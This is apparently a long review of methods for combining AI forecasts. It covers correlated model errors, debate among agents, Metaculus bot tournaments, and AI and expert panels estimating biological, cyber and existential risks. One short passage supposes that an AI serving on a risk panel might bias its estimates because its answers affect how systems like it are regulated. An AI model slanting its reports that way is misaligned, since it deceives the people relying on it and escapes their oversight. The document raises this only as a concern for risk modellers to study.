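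Schoenegger and colleagues asked their questions before anyone knew the answers. Most studies of AI ensembles are retrospective, because researchers can then score thousands of answers at once. Retrospective studies risk leakage, in which a model recalls the outcome instead of forecasting it because its training text includes news from after the event. A search tool can cause the same problem by returning an article from after the forecast date. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that the papers claiming that AI matches superforecasters relied on questions that had already been resolved.

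Leakage can distort both the members' scores and the apparent gain from combining them. Suppose two models each recall the outcomes of a different fifth of the questions. Their errors will look less correlated than they are, because each model is right on questions that the other gets wrong, and averaging them will seem to help. That gain would not carry over to questions about the future.

### How often language models make the same mistake

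The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from exam questions, whose answers are already fixed, so surprising outcomes can't cause the errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

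When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, which had more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Random choice is a low baseline, since people also tend to pick the same tempting wrong answers, but the gap is large.

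Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the first, accuracy mattered more than company. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement rose by about 13 points, even when they came from different companies. Some of this may reflect the questions. Accurate models miss few easy questions, so the ones they miss are more often misleading or have a faulty answer key. Whatever the cause, the most accurate members of an ensemble are the most likely to share mistakes.

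Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A forecast hub that included both as separate members would in effect have counted one model twice.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved Metaculus forecasting questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

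Leakage was a serious risk because the questions were resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Removing the flagged questions, 27% of the total, left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. The filter would miss a leak that moved a model only partway to the right answer.

The correlation of 0.77 includes surprise, as any correlation between forecasts minus outcomes does, but a rough calculation can separate out the error the models could have avoided. The Metaculus community's forecasts on the same questions had an average squared error of 0.084, so surprise can't account for much more than that. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, of which any two models shared about 0.125, given the correlation of 0.77. Subtracting 0.084 for surprise leaves about 0.04 of shared, avoidable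 error, and each model also had about 0.04 of its own. The models' avoidable errors therefore had a correlation of at least about 0.5.

Even that figure may overstate how similar the errors of today's bots are. Spiro's models received only the question and its background, without any recent news, so all three lacked the same information. Spiro's comparison with human crowds, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, is also shaky because the human figures come from other questions. The errors of professional economists who forecast US growth had a correlation of 0.80, so human forecasters' errors can be highly correlated too.

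Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had begun to copy AI, which would make people less useful as a check on AI forecasts. Community forecasts did move towards the models' answers after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the movement disappeared once Spiro allowed for the community's general drift towards the true outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out modest copying.

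### Thirty answers from one model

Asking one model many times is the cheapest way to build an ensemble. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the gain from doing this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They used 2.5 million answers from 15 openly available models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. Because the true values range from tiny fractions to astronomical numbers, they measured errors in powers of ten, so answering 10,000 when the truth is 1,000,000 is an error of 2.

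An answer's error has two parts. One is the model's average error on that question, which all its answers share. The other is the answer's distance from the model's average answer. Averaging the model's answers removes the second part and leaves the first.

In the typical model, the error shared by all its answers made up about 91% of the error variance. By the formula for the effective number of members, thirty answers were therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%, and no model's by more than 5.4%. If the answers had been scattered around the truth instead of around the model's mistaken average, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

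Single answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. If two models are equally good, averaging one answer from each should reduce the squared error by about 20%, while averaging thirty answers from one of them should reduce it by only about 9%.

| Method | Compared with | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty answers from one model | One answer | −1.7% |
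| Five answers from one model, then debate | One answer | −2.1% |
| More randomness in the model's answers | The same team with less randomness | Less than 1% |
| Thirty answers, corrected using questions with known answers | One answer | −4.3% |
| Five models of similar accuracy | Five answers from each model alone | −6.6% |
| Best mixture that included other models | The best single model's own team | +3.4% |

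Disagreement alone doesn't make an ensemble better, as the third row shows. Raising the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, quadrupled the spread of the answers but hardly changed the team's error, because the added variation was unrelated to the truth. The correction in the fourth row worked better than the extra answers did. It removed each model's general tendency to guess too high or too low, much as recalibration does for a seasonal climate model.

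All 15 models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Fortuna and Bertalanič also switched off the modes in which models reason at length before answering. A frontier model may vary more from one answer to the next or make smaller shared errors, and the study can't show which. One small model was an exception on a set of 15 questions about how many objects a container held. Its error fell by 22% with thirty answers, because a larger share of its error there varied from answer to answer.

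### Mixing different models

None of the 4,928 combinations of two to five models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried beat the single most accurate model. But 99.8% of them beat the average of their own members' teams. Combining different models helped, but not enough to make up for including worse ones.

For two unbiased forecasts with an error correlation of 0.6, a plain average beats the better one only if the worse one's error is less than 23% larger. The best model's error was 1.63. The five models closest to one another in accuracy had errors of 2.08 to 2.32, which are 28% to 43% above the best model's and so exceed that limit. A mixture of those five had a slightly lower error than the best member's own team, though the difference could be chance.

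Aitchison and colleagues found that mixing models of similar skill did help. They tested five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Four were commercial or open models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5), and the fifth was an OpenAI open model that the researchers had trained further on forecasting questions. They scored all 101 possible teams that gave five answers per question, with at most three from any one model. The best team used two answers from the further-trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

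They then left out one model at a time, let the rest of the team adjust, and measured how much the best possible score fell.

| Model left out | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | under 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | under 0.1 |

Grok ranked only third when each model forecast alone, but it was the hardest to replace. Its probabilities were further from those of the other commercial models, while GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar answers that either could stand in for the other. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the models' probabilities, so surprising outcomes didn't affect the measure. But an erratic model would also look different from the rest, so the loss in score without Grok matters more than its dissimilarity.

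A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A loss of 1.7 points means giving the actual outcome about 1.2% less probability, roughly the gap between the bots and the Pros in spring 2026. That is a small effect to measure on 113 questions, and the study reports no confidence intervals. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the best of the 101 teams and to score it, so its lead is probably partly luck.

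The study was also retrospective. The models' training data ended before the tournament began, which rules out the simplest kind of leakage, but their searches could use sources from any time before a question's resolution date, possibly including news that a live forecaster couldn't have read. The researchers also work at Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, and their own model got the largest share of the winning team. These limits don't make the ranking wrong, and Grok's value is consistent with theory and with what other developers do. The best-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament, which finished eleventh, included Grok because its errors had a low correlation with those of other models.

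Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out the limit for yes-or-no answers. They assume that all the models are equally accurate and that a hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the question, makes them err together. If each model has an accuracy of $\alpha$ and the hidden scores behind their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, even the best way of combining an unlimited number of models leaves an error rate of

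$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With models that are right 80% of the time, the error rate can fall from 20% to 6% if $\rho$ is 0.3, but only to 14% if it is 0.6 and to 19% if it is 0.9. They also proved that picking the most accurate models is the best strategy when errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a better method starts with one model and repeatedly adds whichever contributes the most new information. On two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews, this beat picking the most accurate models. The best groups of influenza and COVID-19 models likewise weren't always the best individual models.

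### A vote of fifteen models on Colombian law

An equal-vote ensemble does worst when its members differ widely in skill. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly and the worst 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, about ten points above the models' average but below four of the individual models.

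When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues contrast the vote's accuracy with the 98.4% of questions that at least one model got right, and conclude that the group "knows" answers that no vote can recover. The 98.4% is much weaker evidence than it seems, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

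Models can share a mistake when they all lack the same source, which explains some of the shared errors here. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a court ruling from after the models' training. Supplying the missing document would have helped with these questions, while adding more models would not. The questions test knowledge of the law, not forecasting, so the results don't show how much a vote would lose on future events.

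### Debate

Developers also let copies of a model (agents) exchange answers and revise them, hoping the group will find its own mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five agents answer independently and then revise their answers over two rounds. The spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, but the shared error on each question changed by less than 1%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents ended up giving exactly the same number on half or more of the questions.

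The debate reduced the team's total error slightly, from 2.25 for the plain average to 2.23, at three times the cost of the first answers. But agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. The error apparently fell because the agents had another attempt, while seeing the other answers made them agree.

The spread of answers after a debate is therefore a bad guide to uncertainty. A linear pool gets much of its width from disagreement among its members, and a pool of the agents' answers after the debate would be about 15 times narrower than one from before it, with almost the same error. Anyone who wants to know how uncertain the answer is should keep the first-round answers.

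In 22.5% of the teams, a software fault caused the program to misread an answer and show the wrong number to another agent. Excluding those teams did not change the results for teams made up of copies of one model. For teams that mixed different models, the results depended on whether the affected teams were included, so Fortuna and Bertalanič drew no conclusion about mixed teams.

### Team size in live tournaments

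Live results avoid leakage, and Metaculus's tournaments also avoid choosing the winners in hindsight. In spring 2026, the organisers ranked the bots on questions the Pros didn't answer, formed teams from the top of that ranking and compared each team with the Pros on the 99 shared questions. A user choosing bots in advance faces much the same decision.

According to Metaculus, the top-ranked bot scored −4.51 against the Pros. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and a team of four did best, although the differences between these sizes were too small to trust. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at around fifty bots. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, which is what an open forecast hub would have scored if it had weighted every submission equally.

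A median protects an ensemble against a few faulty forecasts but not against a majority of weak ones. Many of the weaker bots were also near-copies of one another. Metaculus entered 65 bots in spring, all with the same prompt, and only one finished in the top twenty. Small ensembles were nearly as good as large ones for influenza and COVID-19 too, but adding more models usually did little harm there, because the hubs' models differed less in skill than these bots do.

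Averaging seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, yet the two groups performed almost equally well as teams. One likely reason is that the Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's forecast already reflected some of what the others knew. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, and their developers built them separately.

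There is less evidence for averaging forecasts within a single bot. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compared the spring scores of about 41 bots with their makers' answers to a survey. Bots that aggregated several forecasts scored slightly lower than those that didn't, and so did bots that mixed several models, but neither difference was significant. With so few bots, none of the 33 features tested was significant after correction for multiple tests, not even the use of GPT-5.4, which had the strongest correlation with scores (0.42). Developers with weaker models may also rely most on averaging, so the survey can't show how averaging affected any one bot's score.

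### AI systems that write epidemic models

AI can also contribute to an epidemic hub by writing a statistical program that makes the forecasts, as does the system in Google's 2025 paper on AI-written scientific software. A language model writes a program, the system scores it on past data, and a search procedure selects which versions the model tries to improve next. A person has to supply the data and the scoring rule, but not the forecasting method.

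For COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, the system produced 14 programs that forecast better than the CDC hub's ensemble and every individual model in the hub. If that held in live use, it would be a larger change for the hubs than any of the combination rules, since the ensemble has usually matched or beaten its best members.

However, Google's system was tested retrospectively. Google's researchers already had the season's figures when the system wrote its programs, while the hub's teams had to submit forecasts before the outcome, using the latest data with whatever errors it contained. A language model may also have learned from articles about the season it is supposed to forecast, or from later papers on which methods worked. This leakage is subtler than recalling an outcome, because it affects the program's design and checking the program's input data wouldn't reveal it.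 The evidence for Google DeepMind's hurricane model is stronger, because forecasters have scored it live over two seasons.

Fourteen programs may also add much less to an ensemble than fourteen members usually would, because their errors are likely to resemble one another's and those of existing members. The programs came from one search that rewarded the same score on the same data, and some combined the methods of models already in the hub. A hub could measure what one program adds by accepting it as a live member and comparing the ensemble with and without it over a full winter before admitting the rest.

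## Combining AI estimates of rare and unresolved risks

A forecasting hub can test a new model over one winter because the winter brings thousands of outcomes. An agency estimating the chance that someone will use AI to start an epidemic next year has no comparable set of outcomes. AI systems can estimate such risks in minutes, and averaging their estimates is easy, but the agency usually can't check the average against past outcomes as a hub can.

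### What a hub has and a risk assessment lacks

The biggest difference is that rare risks produce few outcomes to score. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. Suppose one member of an ensemble gives 0.3% a year and another gives 1.5%. The chance of thirty years without such an epidemic would be 91% if the lower estimate is right and 64% if the higher one is, so thirty such years would favour the lower estimate by only 1.4 to 1, although the two differ fivefold. Nobody can set weights from scores that separate members this slowly, or check calibration or coverage without outcomes.

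A naive baseline, which forecasts that last year's value will persist, doesn't help because it gives this epidemic no chance and would score perfectly until the first disaster. Risk modellers instead estimate how often the harm would happen without AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack and found the data thin, because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. The data may get thinner, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect that attacks made without AI will become harder to identify as AI spreads.

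Risk estimates also have no common archive. They appear in separate reports that define the event differently, such as 100,000 deaths in one year or an existential catastrophe by 2100, so researchers can't compare the members on the same targets. Even a good archive would show only how similar the estimates are. Two members that both give 1% may be right or may have relied on the same mistaken study, and their error correlation can't be measured without outcomes.

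Finally, a risk assessment may have estimates from only three teams, whereas the US COVID-19 hub received forecasts from 67. The median of three estimates is just one team's estimate.

Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that risk models are normally tested against outcomes, but these models are meant to help prevent those outcomes.

### Rules for one event

For a single event, each member's forecast is one probability, and there are three common ways to combine several. The mean is the linear pool applied to one event. The median takes the middle estimate. The third rule converts each probability *p* to log-odds,

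$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

then averages these and converts the result back to a probability. The rules nearly agree when the members do, but they can differ severalfold when one member stands apart.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 20% | 7.7% | 2% | 3.6% |
| 1%, 2%, 50% | 17.7% | 2% | 5.6% |
| 0.001%, 2%, 20% | 7.3% | 2% | 0.4% |

The highest estimate dominates the mean. The average of log-odds is also sensitive to very low estimates, and a single estimate of 0% makes the combined estimate zero. The median is not sensitive to either extreme.

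The choice of combining method can change a decision. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a loss of $10 billion. If it costs $500 million, it is worth buying when the risk is above 5%. With the estimates in the top row, only an agency that uses the mean would buy it. If it costs $300 million, the threshold falls to 3%, and an agency that averages log-odds would also buy it. An agency that uses the median would not buy it at either price.

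On ordinary questions, the median has a small advantage over the mean. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compared the two on human forecasts from ForecastBench and found that the median's Brier score was about 1% lower for superforecasters and about 9% lower for the general public. The median discards extreme answers, which helps when most of them are careless. But for a rare risk, the member with the high estimate may be the only one who knows about a particular danger.

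As with scenario projections, the better rule depends on why the members disagree. If their estimates rest on rival theories of the risk, each equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is the mean of the estimates, 7.7%. If the estimates differ only by noise, averaging their log-odds cancels much of it. It is often hard to tell which case applies to AI estimates of a catastrophe.

Another advantage of the mean is that it preserves totals when a risk assessment adds up scenarios. Suppose two kinds of catastrophe can't both happen. One member gives them chances of 1% and 20%, and another gives 20% and 1%, so both put the total at 21%. Averaging the probabilities gives 10.5% for each kind and keeps the total at 21%, while averaging the log-odds gives 4.8% for each and a total of 9.6%.

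### Extremizing

All of these rules sometimes give estimates that are too moderate. Suppose two forecasters both start from 50%, and each then finds an independent clue that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had both clues would say 84%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that each forecast gives some weight to the starting point, which the combined forecast should count only once. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined probability further from the middle.

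Theory supports extremizing, which moves a combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The problem that Gneiting and Ranjan found in linear pools also affects forecasts of single events, where an average of differing calibrated probabilities is not extreme enough. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of them, because it doesn't combine all the information the forecasters hold. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) adds that when forecasters differ in how much they know, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve a combined forecast than to worsen it. This helps to explain why extremizing does well on large sets of questions.

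Rare risks raise a problem that the 50% example hides. The push should be away from the starting point, and for a rare event this is far below 50%. In one of the models in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, *k* equally informed experts with separate evidence have an average forecast of $\bar p$, and the best combination is

$$\hat p=p_0+kw\,(\bar p-p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting probability, and $kw$ is always above 1. Suppose the starting probability is 0.5%, three experts with separate evidence all reach 2%, and $kw$ is 2. The combined forecast should be 3.5%. Extremizing by doubling the log-odds, which pushes the forecast away from 50%, would instead turn the same 2% into 0.04%. That is below the starting probability, even though each expert's evidence raised the estimate.

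Even when extremizing moves an estimate in the right direction, it assumes that the members know different things. AI systems often don't, because they share much of their training text and search results. If three systems reach 2% from the same study, someone with all their information would still say 2%, and extremizing would count the study more than once. Forecasters normally use resolved questions to choose how far to push an estimate, which isn't possible for unresolved risks. For both reasons, a plain average is safer.

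### Language models in place of experts

Risk modellers have turned to AI mainly because experts are scarce. Murray and colleagues built their cyber models from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They asked experts to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. One model, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, required 50 estimates per person. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

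The nine used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss one another's reasoning, and then revise. Murray and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different invented experts for all nine models. Only the ransomware model had both panels, so it is the only one that allows a direct comparison.

The AI panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so if the AI panel's figures for attackers, attacks and damage are each half the human panel's, its estimate of total harm is one-eighth of the human estimate. In the full model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI panel's.

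The AI panel also had a narrower spread, which affected the other models. In two of the nine models, giving attackers the best AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts predicted current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the ranges for attacks without AI. When a few huge losses make up much of the expected harm, giving them less weight lowers the average even if the typical attack becomes more damaging. The apparent benefit is therefore partly a by-product of the method, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

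Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested AI panels more thoroughly, starting with quantities whose true values were known. Each panel saw how often various AI agents had succeeded on a set of hacking tasks and predicted the success rate of an agent left out of that data. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other agents missed by 12 to 20. However, the ranges the panelists gave contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time.

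They then repeated three studies of human experts. One was *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a cyber study that invited twenty experts, seven of whom answered every question. Its two groups of humans differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one group by 5.0 points and Claude's by 12.8. An AI panel's apparent accuracy can therefore depend on which humans it is compared with.

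Another of the studies shows how AI panels can share a mistake. The task was to estimate how much ransomware victims hand over when they pay. The instructions listed that amount, $550,000, and the share of victims who pay, 30%. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from the product, $165,000. Panels running on models from different companies all made this error, so averaging them would have kept it. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the models' reasoning, and rewording the question closed most of the gap with the human panel.

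The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. Human experts are not a reliable benchmark either. Their estimates date from before 2019, and when Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1's panel later observations, its estimates fell by a further 11% to 28%.

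Inventing different experts did little to make the AI panels diverse, so five invented experts on one model are closer to one ensemble member than to five. In the ransomware study, two invented experts on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same invented expert on two different models differed by 4.8. After the experts saw a summary of the panel's views, the gap between experts on one model shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) found even less variety in economic forecasts. The middle half of its AI panel's forecasts usually spanned less than 0.001 percentage points, about a hundredth of the human spread.

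Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, since these panels use AI to estimate the dangers of AI. A capable system might recognise that its answers will affect how people regulate systems like it. If several panel members ran on related models, they would share any resulting bias, and there are no outcomes that would expose it.

### Human panels

People have had trouble agreeing on these risks too. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers hoped that discussion and prizes would produce a consensus, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups did not converge.

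A smaller project looked only at AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes 22 people who disagreed about the danger and worked together to find out why. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The mean of these estimates is 10%, and averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. Neither is close to either group's estimate. The median of all participants' estimates would depend mainly on how many people the organisers invited from each side.

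Results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey by the same institute, are more mixed. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. But experts and superforecasters, as groups, now give similar forecasts on some broad questions. In spring 2026, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity has, and the superforecasters gave 34% (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Nine months earlier, the superforecasters had expected noticeably less of AI than the experts did. These questions concern AI's impact, not catastrophe, so they don't show that the gap over existential risk has closed.

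Panels are even harder to combine when they define the risk differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 85%. But the risks surely overlap, and a catastrophic outcome in one area can be far less severe than an existential catastrophe. Averaging the 85% with the sceptics' 0.12% would therefore not estimate the probability of either outcome.

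### Scoring members on related questions

If a risk won't resolve, an organiser can score members on questions that will. The persuasion tournament is the best test so far because 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but not clearly more accurate than extending past trends. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

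The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about risk by 2100 were all close to zero, so weighting members by their accuracy scores would barely change the combined probability of a catastrophe. Many of the resolved questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, so the scores favor anyone who habitually gives low probabilities, even though that habit might lead them to underestimate the risk of a catastrophe.

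The resolved questions did show a shared bias. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and domain experts 24.6%. For example, superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, so any average of the two would also have been far too low. But both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so forecasters don't always underestimate technology.

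General accuracy may not carry over to important subjects either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million resolved questions, crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some highly consequential areas.

A proxy is more useful if it is a step toward the harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe such a proxy in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In summer 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models. Before the results came out, 77 experts and superforecasters predicted them.

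| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although the differences between groups could be chance. All the groups expected language models to help, but the models made no significant difference in the trial. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better.

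The trial still did little to settle the risk. Before the results, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial gave a median of 0.18%, so using only their estimates would have lowered the median somewhat, but the change would have been small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

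Some organisers make a question resolvable by letting the panel decide it later. LEAP, for example, asks for the chance that most of its panelists will one day agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion, which can share their own bias. This framing is also easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error about it in its first report (see the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*).

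### Estimates under stated scenarios

Members that give different total risks may disagree about only one input. Suppose both use the biorisk survey's figures, a 0.3% annual risk now and 1.5% if language models gain the listed capabilities. One assigns an 80% chance that language models already have them, which gives a total risk of 1.26%. The other assigns a 10% chance, which gives 0.42%. The threefold difference comes entirely from their estimates of the language models' capabilities, which laboratories can test. If a test shows that the language models have those capabilities, both members should move to 1.5%, and a combination of their original totals would be out of date.

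*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies this idea to whole risk models by estimating each factor at several levels of AI capability, so modellers can update the risk estimate whenever a new system passes a harder test. Parry and colleagues did something similar with their trial. The median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices with language models succeeded, against 5% without, and to 1.3% if 50% of those with language models succeeded.

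These estimates are still judgements, and nobody can score the ones whose scenario doesn't occur. The capability benchmarks may also be a poor guide. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than building up an estimate from benchmark scores. The modellers conceded that relying on two cyber benchmarks was probably their method's main limitation, and that some experts found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the attack step they were estimating. Asking for both a direct estimate and a built-up one is a sensible check, because a large gap between them shows that the expert or the model has left something out.

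### Publishing the spread

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) publishes its members' estimates beside the combined figure. For an unintentional biological or chemical catastrophe, its forecasters gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%, and the group reported a combined 2.6%. Readers who prefer the mean can calculate it, 4.3%. They can also see that the forecasters nearly agreed on deliberate biological attack, with estimates of 2%, 2% and 2.5%, although the combined figure of 2.2% is almost the same as the 2.6% for unintentional catastrophe.

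For a single decision that can't wait, the mean already accounts for the disagreement. The spread matters if the agency can learn more before deciding. With estimates of 1%, 2% and 20% and a 5% threshold, the safeguard would waste money if either of the lower estimates is right, so it is worth paying to find out whether the highest one is.

A panel's estimates can converge without becoming much more accurate, as happened in the debates between AI agents. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend looking at first-round estimates and at the differences between underlying models. The human panel on the laboratory trial also converged, with a much narrower range of outbreak risk estimates in the follow-up survey. But its members had seen both the trial results and each other's forecasts, so the results may account for only part of the agreement.

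A wide spread can also mislead. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) studied a panel of differently configured Gemini models that forecast asset prices. The panel's errors were larger when its members disagreed more, but so were the errors of a forecast of no change. Disagreement mostly reflected price volatility, and a simple measure of volatility identified the reliable forecasts better. Disagreement in an AI panel about a risk may likewise reflect only that the question is hard, which its users already knew.

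### Members with different data or methods

The remaining remedy is to find members that are less alike. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping several risk models with different structures. They note that two models can give different estimates of a loss yet rank the possible safeguards in the same order. An agency choosing between safeguards may need only the ranking.

But models with different structures can share an assumption. Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs whose dependence would need to be estimated, which gives modellers a strong reason to ignore it. Most risk models also cover only a few of the ways harm could happen, and Jackson and colleagues suggest treating many of their results as lower bounds. An average of lower bounds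 is still a lower bound, so an agency knows the direction of this shared bias and can at least allow for it, as the IPCC did when it discounted climate models that warmed too fast. The IPCC could use a long temperature record to decide how large its correction should be, while an agency assessing AI risk would have to guess.

Members that draw on different evidence are more promising. An ensemble could include an AI panel, a group of people who do the relevant work, a count of recorded incidents and a laboratory trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey that asked about cybercrime losses and smaller harm events as well as a catastrophe. The losses and smaller events could supply regular outcomes to compare with the members' estimates.

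### The case for one well-tested system

Given these difficulties, an agency might do better to choose the best AI forecaster and test it thoroughly. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Adding weaker systems to the best one would probably make the forecasts worse, as happened in Metaculus's summer tournament. A single system can also give consistent answers across scenarios, and its users don't have to choose a combination rule, which can change the estimated risk from 2% to 7.7%. They can change one piece of evidence, rerun the system and see how the estimate changes. With several systems, it is harder to trace why the combined estimate changed.

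This is a strong case against large ensembles of similar bots. It is a weaker case for relying on one system, because that system's reputation comes from tests on questions that resolve. Alexander lists conditional questions, which most risk models depend on, among those where AI has yet to show skill. In the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions did not predict their views on long-term risk, and nobody has shown that it predicts AI systems' views any better.

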